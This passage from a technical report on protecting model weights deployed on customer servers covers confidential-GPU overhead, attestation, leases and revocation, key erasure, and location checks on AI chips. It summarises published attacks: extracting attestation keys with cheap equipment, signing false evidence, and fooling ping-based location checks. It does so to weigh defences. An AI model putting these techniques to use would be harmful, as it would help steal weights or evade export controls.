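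| Yin and Wang | B300, several serving set-ups | 13–27% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, two smaller models | 15% and 17.5% less output |

None of these measurements comes from a chip maker, but Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential cloud computing, and many of their B300 figures come from single runs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, higher than the table's figures because they divide by the slower, confidential rate and the table divides by the normal rate. They also found that users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first word of an answer in confidential mode. The larger of their two models reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in that mode and at about 40 without it. They suggest starting with 15 to 25 percent spare capacity on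 similar machines.

For the hospital, a loss of 3 percent is like giving up two of its 64 chips, and a loss of 35 percent is like giving up 22. The loss also tends to be smaller for longer answers. In one series of tests on eight B200s, it fell from about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens to about 1 percent for answers of 2,048, give or take two points. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found, on NVIDIA's H200, that the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches and falls as they grow. The hospital would therefore lose relatively more when doctors ask short questions and get short answers.

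The choice of chip also affects how many servers the model needs. A server with eight B200s has nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for the developer's one-terabyte model. With eight 80-gigabyte chips per server, the model would need two servers. Confidential mode currently blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different servers, so data would have to take an indirect route. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the model.

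Loading the model can also be slow. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds to load on the B300 with the default software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels at once. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, but a server that runs for weeks rarely does either.

On these figures, speed is no longer a good reason to leave weights unprotected on a customer's machines, if the software is optimized. Fine-tuning is harder to speed up. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between the AI chips, which better software does not remove.

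### What approved software can still do

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. Suppose the developer's serving program includes a backup command that writes the decrypted weights to a disk, which an engineer added for maintenance and forgot to remove. The program has the approved measurement, so the broker releases the key, and a hospital administrator who finds the command can export the model. Siddique makes the same point about WCM and says someone has to review the serving program for ways to export weights or keys. An attacker could also export the model by exploiting an ordinary bug in the approved program.

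The hospital has the opposite worry, that the program might send patient records to the developer. If the code is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly, the hospital can compile it and check that its measurement matches the one in the manifest. If the code is secret, the hospital learns only that a program with a certain hash is running. Imamura traces this objection to Sadeghi and Stüble, who pointed out in 2004 that a program's hash identifies it but doesn't guarantee anything about what it does.

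NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that the two sides agree on signed software, permitted network connections and rules for logs, and add a review of the source code or an outside audit where the stakes are high. The network rules probably help the hospital most, because it can block unapproved connections without reading any code. The same document lists what the design does not protect against:

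- malicious software from the model provider
- vulnerable code inside the protected machine
- an application that logs the data it handles
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing
- physical attacks

The customer can also switch the machine off at any time, and nothing here stops it from training an imitation on the model's answers.

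On B300 servers, the customer's staff run the software that controls the links between AI chips. Yin and Wang found that the evidence does not cover this software, its settings or the routes it programs, so the developer has to trust what the customer says about them.

Everyone also has to trust the chip makers. The broker accepts a chip's signature because a chain of certificates links the chip to a root key that belongs to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Someone who stole a root key, or a government that forced a company to use it, could certify a fake chip with no protection. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the same job on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes results harder to fake, but it puts the weights at more risk, because a flaw in any one of the systems can leak them.

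### Customers with physical access

In October 2025, researchers showed they could extract attestation keys. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign false evidence, and a broker that checks only the signature cannot tell that the evidence is false.

Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) by saying that the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are outside what its protection covers. AMD takes the same position, according to Rezabek and colleagues, and NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks. The chip makers designed these products mainly for cloud computing, where customers worry about a provider's software and staff accounts but can reasonably expect the building to be physically secure. That assumption is much weaker when the developer sends its weights to a customer's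 own building. The developer wants to keep the hospital group from getting the weights, but the hospital group controls access to the server room.

Releasing keys on a customer's premises therefore protects well against outside hackers and ordinary administrators, but much less well against a customer willing to tamper with its own hardware. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but a state or a rival company might well spend $1,000 to obtain a model that cost many millions to train.

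Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. The proposals so far instead try to prove that a machine is somewhere nobody can tamper with it. Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Their method links this evidence to the processor's own, so that an attacker cannot combine reports from two machines. They built a prototype on Google Cloud. They trust the provider because it would probably lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its customers.

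Sakurai's system needs no extra component. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it manages, and the broker compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence. An attacker who extracts a key from his own machine gains little, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's number, which the organisation has not certified. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. He cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for the reports that Rezabek and colleagues use. Either delay is trivial here, because the broker releases the key only once each time a server starts.

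Sakurai also compares his system with three existing schemes. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let the owner of an Intel machine vouch for it in much the same way. AMD certifies signing keys for registered cloud providers, so a report signed with one shows which provider it came from. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their verified locations. It may send members to inspect a machine in person, and a majority of members must approve each new entry. This process is slower and more expensive, but it suits parties that don't trust any single organisation.

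All of these schemes depend on the physical security provided by whoever vouches for the machine. If the hospital group signs certificates for its own servers, the developer learns nothing new, because it already knew the servers were the hospital group's. The proof is much more useful if the servers are in a data centre run by an independent company that both sides trust. But the hospital group would then give up some of the control over its hardware that made it want the model on its own premises.

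### Auditing weights that the auditor cannot see

The same hardware can help an auditor test a model that its developer wants to keep secret. Ordinarily, either the developer gives the auditor the weights, or the auditor gives the developer the test questions and has to trust the reported score. The developer could also train the model to answer those questions.

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each side checks the measurement of the software inside a trusted execution environment, then sends its encrypted files there. The software decrypts the model and the test, runs one against the other in a sandbox, and releases only the overall result. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log. When someone later uses the model in another such environment, the software there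 can check that the weights have the hash from the audit. This would let the hospital confirm, without seeing the weights, that the encrypted model on its servers is the one that passed a medical safety test.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three tests of 500 prompts each. It worked, but produced fewer than two tokens per second because the Amazon system it used has no protected AI chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for the same model on an ordinary processor and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version using protected AI chips might cost as little as five times the normal price, which looks pessimistic compared with the later speed measurements. Compression also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9 to 51.4 percent, so an audit of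 a compressed model is only a rough guide to the full model.

Imamura applies the idea to secret source code as well as weights, using automated checks such as searches for security flaws. His prototype runs a standard security scanner on Python code inside an Intel trusted execution environment. He also points out that a developer could abuse genuine certificates by running 20 audits and publishing only the three that went well. A regulator or customer should therefore specify the test and its settings in advance, and refuse certificates for any other test or settings.

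## Ending access: expiry, revocation lists and key destruction

Attestation lets a developer choose which machines receive the key to its weights, but the developer also needs a way to end that access. The hospital group's licence runs out on 31 March, and the developer may discover a breach of contract, a flaw in the serving software or a tampered server long before then.

### Switching off a hosted model

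Revocation is easiest when customers can reach the model only through the developer's own service, because the developer can simply refuse the next request.

Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic announced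 the shutdown on 12 June but did not say exactly when access ended. About 24 hours after the letter arrived, Bloomberg Government reported that both models were off.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Some US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The cut-off was fast, but it reached beyond the users the order covered. Anthropic could not tell which users those were, so the order interrupted a model that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. To revoke access selectively, a developer has to know in advance who its customers are.

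OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor, a programming tool that offers OpenAI's models, moved much more slowly. This time the models' developer made the decision itself. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident the new owner would respect its terms of service. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. On 28 August OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, proposing to end access 76 days later, on 12 November, and it withheld new models in the meantime.

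The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says that OpenAI extended access on 12 November itself without naming a new date. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI could presumably have blocked requests from Cursor, now called Grok Build, within minutes, so the slow pace came from the contract and OpenAI's wish to give developers time.

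### Revocation lists and leases

The hospital group runs the model itself, so its doctors' questions never reach the developer, but the developer can still refuse to release the key again. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many machines, involves the key's owner in every release. The owner can run a service that holds the key and can refuse a request even from a machine that has passed attestation. But a server that already has the key doesn't need another release until it restarts, which might be months away.

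A revocation list can end access to a model on a running server. It is a signed list of licences that the developer has cancelled. The server downloads the list regularly and stops the model if its own licence is on the list. However, the hospital controls the network and can block the download.

Sending the order directly has the same weakness. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for adapters, small sets of weights that add specialist knowledge to a model. The owner sends a signed revocation request to the protected program, which wipes the adapters and returns a signed confirmation. The paper says that revocation takes effect immediately, but only if the request arrives, and a customer who wants to keep the adapters can block it by unplugging the network cable.

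If no revocation list arrives, the software can either keep running (failing open) or stop (failing closed). If it keeps running, the customer can defeat any revocation by blocking the network, but if it stops, hospital wards lose access to the model whenever a network fault blocks the list.

A lease lets the developer end access without reaching the server. The permission ends at a set time unless the broker renews it, so the developer can revoke it by declining to renew, and a customer who blocks the connection only loses the chance of a renewal. A revocation list can work almost the same way if the software won't run with a list more than, say, 24 hours old. The list is easier to distribute because the same file can serve every customer. With a lease, the broker can ask for fresh attestation at each renewal and notice if the software has changed.

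### How long a revoked customer can continue

The longest that a customer can go on using the model after the developer decides to revoke is

$$T_{\max} = L_{\text{remaining}} + G + \varepsilon$$

where $L_{\text{remaining}}$ is the time left on the current lease, $G$ is the grace period and $\varepsilon$ is the clock error, meaning how far the customer's clock may fall behind during the lease. Suppose the lease lasts 24 hours and the grace period is one hour. If the developer decides to revoke just after a renewal, the hospital can use the model for up to 25 hours, plus the clock error. An ordinary computer clock drifts by perhaps a second a day, which hardly matters. If the customer can set the clock back, though, the last term has no limit.

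The grace period is meant for technical faults. A developer can try to deny it to customers whose access it has deliberately revoked by sending them a signed order to stop at once. But a hostile customer can block that order, and the software cannot distinguish a blocked order from a broken connection. The developer therefore has to include the full grace period when estimating how long revocation could take.

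Shorter leases reduce this exposure but make the customer more dependent on the broker. If a server with a lease of length $L$ tries to renew at intervals of $r$, it can survive any broker outage shorter than $L - r + G$. The worst case is an outage that begins just before a renewal attempt. Leaving out clock error, the figures for three possible settings are:

| Lease | Renewal attempts | Grace period | Longest use after revocation | Broker outage the customer can always survive |
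|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 1 hour | 25 hours | Up to 19 hours |
| 1 hour | Every 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 70 minutes | Up to 55 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Every minute | 1 minute | 6 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |

A broker that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If all that downtime came in one night, a hospital with 24-hour leases would not notice. With one-hour leases, its wards would lose access to the model for nearly eight hours, although the hospital had done nothing wrong. The developer could run a second broker somewhere else, but it would then have to protect another machine that can release keys.

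A hospital also needs a plan for when a lease runs out. In its slides, DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, gives the example of a patient inside a scanner. It recommends repeating attestation between procedures and defining a clinically safe fallback instead of switching the system off abruptly. The hospital group's fallback might be an older model that runs without a lease.

For most commercial licences, a one-day lease is probably short enough. A customer that has used the model honestly for two months gains little from another 25 hours, and one that intends to steal the weights can try at any time while the lease is valid. Very short leases make more sense where a few hours of misuse could do serious harm, such as with a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

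### What a renewal rule needs to work

Under the Weight Custody Manifest, software that fails to renew its lease on schedule must stop serving and wipe its key. Siddique adds in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation that the team deploying the model must connect this rule to the serving loop and a suitable time source.

The serving loop is the part of the program that receives and answers requests. If a background task marks the lease as expired but the loop never reads the mark, the model keeps answering. Checking the lease only when each request arrives may not be enough either, because a single request to an AI agent can start hours of work. Checking every few seconds would solve this with almost no overhead.

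The clock is harder to get right because an ordinary virtual machine takes its time from the host computer, which the hospital controls. Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines can instead use a hardware counter that the host cannot turn back. The software can use this counter to measure how long ago it asked for its last renewal. It should count from when it sends the request, because if it counted from when the reply arrived, the hospital could hold the reply back for 20 hours and still get a full 24-hour lease.

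Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has been erased from a real machine's memory. Python may have made copies of the key that the programmer cannot reach. The decrypted weights are a bigger problem because they are already in the AI chips' memory, so the model can run without the key. The software therefore has to clear the weights too, and the simplest way is probably to shut down the virtual machine and reset the chips.

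Software updates also need a form of revocation. Suppose the developer fixes a bug that would let an administrator export the weights. If the broker still accepts the old version's measurement, the hospital can reinstall that version and use the bug. But if the broker cuts off the old version too early, doctors lose answers that are still in progress. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) leaves this problem to future work. It suggests that both parties approve the new version, that the new version receive its key after passing attestation, and that the system coordinate revoking the old version's permission with outstanding requests. The system also needs a rule for the interval between checks. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft that the American research organisation published for public review, has one section on that interval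 and another on what happens to a session after a reboot.

### What happened with web certificates

Websites have used revocable permissions on a much larger scale. A certificate confirms that a website's cryptographic key belongs to the name in the address bar. If someone steals the key, they can impersonate the site, so the company that issued the certificate revokes it, and the browser then has to be notified of the revocation.

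Browsers first used revocation lists and later OCSP, a system in which the browser asks the issuer about one certificate at a time. If the issuer did not answer, most browsers accepted the certificate, because rejecting it would have made thousands of websites unreachable whenever an issuer's server broke down. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can usually block the check too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), which announced that Chrome would stop making online checks by default. Chrome also dropped them because they were slow. A successful check typically took about 300 milliseconds, and the average was close to a second.

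Chrome switched to a short list of important revocations that Google sends to the browser. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that this list covered only 0.35 percent of all revocations. They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that many often failed to check for revocation, and that the mobile browsers never checked.

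Issuers have since moved away from online checks as well. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, made OCSP optional in 2023. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that is one of the largest issuers, closed its OCSP service in August 2025. Earlier that year, the service was handling about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt closed it mainly for privacy, because each request revealed to the issuer which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Revocation lists have partly returned to use. Firefox now downloads a compressed list that covers nearly all revoked certificates, so it can check a certificate without revealing which site the user is visiting.

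The industry has also turned to certificates with shorter lifetimes. A certificate lapses unless it is renewed, and a browser needs only a working clock to enforce the expiry date. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a thief steals a key on a certificate's first day and the victim's browser never checks for revocation, the thief can use the key for up to 398 days under the old limit and 47 under the 2029 limit.

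Expiry causes outages too. In February 2020, Microsoft Teams went down for several hours because Microsoft had let a certificate expire. Revoking many certificates at once is difficult. In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had issued more than 83,000 certificates after a faulty check, and industry rules required it to revoke them within 24 hours. Some customers who ran critical services could not replace theirs in time, so DigiCert gave them several more days.

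This record supports using leases with automatic renewal rather than revocation lists that software may ignore. Revocation was also easier on the web, because browser users generally want stolen certificates to be rejected. But a customer whose licence the developer has revoked may not want the software on its own machine to receive the revocation.

### Revoking trust in a chip

Leases and revocation lists are of little use against someone who signs false evidence with an attestation key extracted from a chip. The signature is still valid, so the broker has to detect the theft another way, for instance by noticing that the same chip seems to be running in two places at once.

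If the broker knows which chip is involved, the remedy is fairly simple. The chip maker adds that chip's certificate to its revocation list, or the organisation that vouched for the machine withdraws its own certificate, as in Sakurai's system. A flaw that affects a whole product line is harder to handle. The chip maker can raise the minimum firmware version, but then every machine without the update fails attestation, including those of honest customers. An update also helps only if firmware can fix the flaw, and the 2025 key extractions relied on how the processors encrypt their memory, which is part of the hardware design. A chip maker would withdraw its root key only in an extreme case, because that would remove the chips from use altogether.

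A revocation also takes time to reach the broker. Intel's data on the status of its processors typically stays valid for about 30 days, and a broker may use a saved copy until it expires. In the worst case, the broker could renew a compromised machine's 24-hour lease on the last of those days, so the machine would keep the model for about a month after Intel revoked its certificate. Fetching new data before each renewal removes most of this delay. NVIDIA's fail-closed rule covers this supporting data too, which protects the developer but adds another service whose failure could stop the model.

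Revoking a chip does not take back secrets it has already received. *SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto et al., 2022) showed that an attacker could use publicly known processor flaws to extract the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on Intel's trusted execution environments to keep transactions private. The key would expose every private transaction since the network began, and excluding the vulnerable machines afterwards would not have made those transactions private again. Likewise, if a developer has released the key to its model weights to a compromised server, revoking the server's chip does not make that key secret again.

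### Destroying the key

Destroying every copy of an encrypted file's key has the same effect as destroying the file. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this cryptographic erase in its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2014), usually known as SP 800-88. It is much faster than overwriting the data. An ordinary hard disk that writes 200 megabytes per second needs about 83 minutes to overwrite the one-terabyte model, but almost no time to overwrite a 32-byte key. Cryptographic erase also makes copies that nobody can find useless, such as an encrypted weights file on a lost backup drive or a thief's laptop.

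Under NIST's conditions for the method, the data must have been encrypted before it went onto the drive, since an earlier unencrypted version might survive there. The owner must also know where the key is stored and be able to destroy every copy, including backups.

For model weights, these conditions are easy to meet only before the first release. Until then, the key ideally has never left the secure hardware that created it, so destroying it there makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Once the hospital's eight servers are running, each has the key or the decrypted weights in memory. Destroying the broker's copy of the key prevents new releases but doesn't affect those servers, which depend on their leases to stop. If a hospital administrator has already saved the key or the decrypted weights, destroying the broker's copy doesn't prevent the weights from being used.

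A developer should also encrypt the model separately for each customer. If all customers shared one key, the developer could not destroy it for the hospital without cutting off everyone else, and a single leaked copy of the key would decrypt every customer's file. Separate encryption takes an extra terabyte of storage per customer, which costs very little compared with the chips.

### Why nobody can prove that a copy is gone

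When the licence ends, the developer would like the hospital to prove that it has deleted the weights. No exchange of ordinary messages can prove this, because a hospital that kept a copy can give the same answers as one that kept none.

Attestation improves on this only for the machine it covers. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* claims that its system leaves adapters "provably erased", because the protected program signs a final report after the cleanup. If the hardware is sound, that report is good evidence that the approved cleanup ran, but it cannot show that nobody extracted the adapters before the cleanup.

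A narrow exception applies to a device whose total memory is known. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a test in which an inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory and then asks for it back. Random data does not compress, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for its old contents. The device must also be unable to get help from another machine during the test. An inspector could, in principle, test the hospital's 64 chips this way with about 5.1 terabytes of random data. The test would not cover the hospital's disks, which are where someone would hide a copy.

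Quantum certified deletion can prove that a recipient has deleted a message, but only if they delete it before receiving the key to decrypt it, as Broadbent and Islam noted. The sender must prepare the particles correctly, and the recipient needs equipment that can keep them intact until the message is read or deleted. A terabyte would need at least 8 trillion particles, and no existing quantum memory comes close to holding that many for 90 days. The developer could instead protect only the model's 256-bit key, but the hospital must read that key to run the model, and after that it can't prove it has deleted the key.

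Later work deals with recipients who need to use what they receive. *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2023) makes the decryption key a quantum state. The customer can decrypt files while holding the key, but can decrypt nothing more once the key has been returned and passes a check. The customer still keeps anything already decrypted, so decrypting the weights once is enough to keep them. Leasing the program itself as a quantum state would avoid this. *Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2021) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no method can do this for every program, even among those that users cannot reconstruct from their outputs. The paper's construction covers only a narrow class of programs, which give the same answer to almost every input, so it does not cover language models.

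## Checking where AI chips are

Unlike a file, a chip can be in only one place, which makes its location worth checking. Governments want to know where chips are mainly to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but officials have no reliable way to track a chip after it is sold. The developer in the hospital example has the same problem, because attestation can show that the 64 chips listed in its policy are the ones responding, but not which building or country they are in.

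### Chip identities and registries

A location check must first identify the responding chip. NVIDIA embeds a digital certificate in each of its data-centre AI chips during manufacture, according to *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, an article on the Vietnamese news site CafeF. The chip signs its replies with an internal private key, which the certificate authenticates.

Officials need a registry to know where a chip is supposed to be, because the key does not show this. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a registry that would list each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and where it is in use. Mobile networks already do something similar for stolen phones. Every phone has its own identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a shared blocklist.

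A registry that recorded only the first buyer would soon be out of date. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that sellers notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, of every export, re-export and change of owner. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which Feldgoise co-wrote, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

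A registry also lets officials notice when chips fail to respond to location checks. If 64 registered chips stop responding, an official can ask their owner why. Without the registry, officials would not know to expect responses from those chips.

### What a fast reply proves

The most promising way to locate a chip from a distance is to time its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number each time, as in attestation. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

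No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes a time $t$, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The time is halved because the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a chip that answers over fibre is at most about 800 km away. IAPS gives the fibre limit as 200 km per millisecond of one-way travel, which is the same rule.

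| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | 400 km |
| 8 milliseconds | 1,200 km | 800 km |
| 133 milliseconds | About 20,000 km, the far side of the Earth | About 13,300 km |

A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested connection. IAPS reports that the average round trip takes about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. Light could travel to the far side of the Earth and back twice in either time.

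IAPS suggests setting a time limit for replies. If a chip takes longer than the limit to answer, officials treat its location as unconfirmed, and the owner has to prove where it is. A smuggler therefore gains nothing by delaying replies.

A stricter time limit is harder to cheat but causes more false alarms. Suppose a server in Seoul has to rule out Qingdao, a Chinese port about 600 km away. A reply within 4 milliseconds does so no matter how the signal travelled. If officials assume that the signal went over fibre, they can allow 6 milliseconds, but a smuggler in Qingdao with a radio link might meet that limit, because radio waves travel through air at almost the full speed of light. An honest chip in Busan, about 325 km from Seoul, could fail the 4-millisecond limit, because the round trip takes at least 3.3 milliseconds over perfectly straight fibre and internet traffic rarely takes a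 straight route. After trying this with real reply times, IAPS thought that limits based on the full speed of light would fail honest chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

The obvious remedy is to put another server in Busan. IAPS expects that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only several servers, because they are far from restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need more, about one for each major city or subregion. Officials can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a reply down.

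Officials can narrow down the location further by using several servers. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle around one server, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. A distant server usually adds little if there is already a nearby one. Even with several servers, the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Over fibre, a signal covers that distance and returns in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay while the chip signs its answer matters. A ping could probably confirm that the hospital group's chips are in the right city, but not that they are in its own data centre.

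### Ways to cheat

Some location systems estimate a chip's most likely position from the pattern of delays, which is more useful than a simple distance limit but easier to fool. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers who added delays could shift the estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

An attacker can also use a private fibre line to make replies arrive faster than expected. If officials assume ordinary internet speeds when they convert delay into distance, the chip will seem closer than it is. IAPS estimates that renting one strand of fibre between Kaliningrad, in Russia, and Gdansk, about 100 km away in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Officials could instead assume that replies travel at the speed of light, which no private line can exceed, but a server in Gdansk would then need a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond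 to rule out Kaliningrad.

Attackers could also target the servers. In work that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of them could move a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Whoever runs them will also have to protect them from intruders.

Stealing the chip's key is more serious, because it defeats even the strictest time limit. A smuggler could put the key on an ordinary computer near the server and use it to answer for a chip in another country. The server would receive a fast reply with a valid signature. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key, as researchers have already done with attestation keys. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their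 prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

### Pings, inspections and inventory reports

CSET compared pings with other ways to check a chip's location, including visits by inspectors, video inspections, chips sent in by mail, inventory tools and satellite positioning. It judged them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. A method roughly meets these criteria if an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to act on, the owner would find it hard to fake, and officials can repeat the check.

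Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. For example, according to IAPS, GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but researchers have faked its signals with equipment that cost about $200, and the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

The table compares pings with inspections and inventory reports, in which the owner lists its own chips. The last row gives CSET's overall judgement.

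| | Pings | Physical inspections | Inventory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | The server times a signed reply | The inspector sees the chip | The outsider relies on the owner's list |
| Accuracy | About 20 miles at best | The exact rack | Whatever the owner writes down |
| Security | Depends on the chip's key and the servers | Depends on honest inspectors and little warning | The owner can leave things out |
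| Repeatability | Cheap and automatic | Every visit takes staff and travel | Cheap |
| CSET's judgement | Meets all four | Meets all four | Falls short on security |

Pings and inspections work well together because a ping can show that something is wrong at a site, and an inspector can then go there to find out what. Inspections are also the main option for a data centre with no outside connection. RAND wants developers to isolate their most valuable weights in such places, so a rule requiring every chip to answer pings would conflict with good security for weights.

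CSET modelled costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is plausible, because a server can test another thousand chips at almost no extra cost, while an inspector has to visit every new site. CSET concludes that officials could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

IAPS, by contrast, estimated in 2024 that a scheme using only software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two studies probably differ mainly in what they include. IAPS priced only a technical system that could check whether a chip is outside the restricted countries. CSET has a much larger operation in mind, in which someone tracks every chip's intended location, a certified operator runs the servers and inspectors follow up suspicious results. Over four years, $1 million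 comes to $250,000 a year, which would pay for very few inspectors.

Much of the extra work comes from false alarms. Suppose a system covers 500,000 chips, and 1 percent fail the location check for innocent reasons such as a broken connection. Officials would have 5,000 failures to explain, or 625 failed servers if each holds eight chips that fail together. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. BIS would probably have to leave most of these cases to the chips' owners and send inspectors only to the worst ones.

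CSET supports location checks, which it expects to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose among methods that meet the four criteria. After a test period, BIS could require particular methods or keep letting companies choose.

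### The evidence of smuggling

Smuggling certainly happens, but nobody knows how much. Feldgoise says that US indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten schemes, but there may be others. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

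In another case, servers containing NVIDIA's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Shanghai is about 3,700 km from Kuala Lumpur, so chips in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Chips in Kuala Lumpur should respond in a few milliseconds. The smugglers could have kept the chips from responding, but a registry would then have shown that a whole shipment was missing.

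Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the American nonprofit C4ADS, identifies three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China:

- purchases by universities
- shipments through Southeast Asia
- a company with a complicated ownership structure that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny

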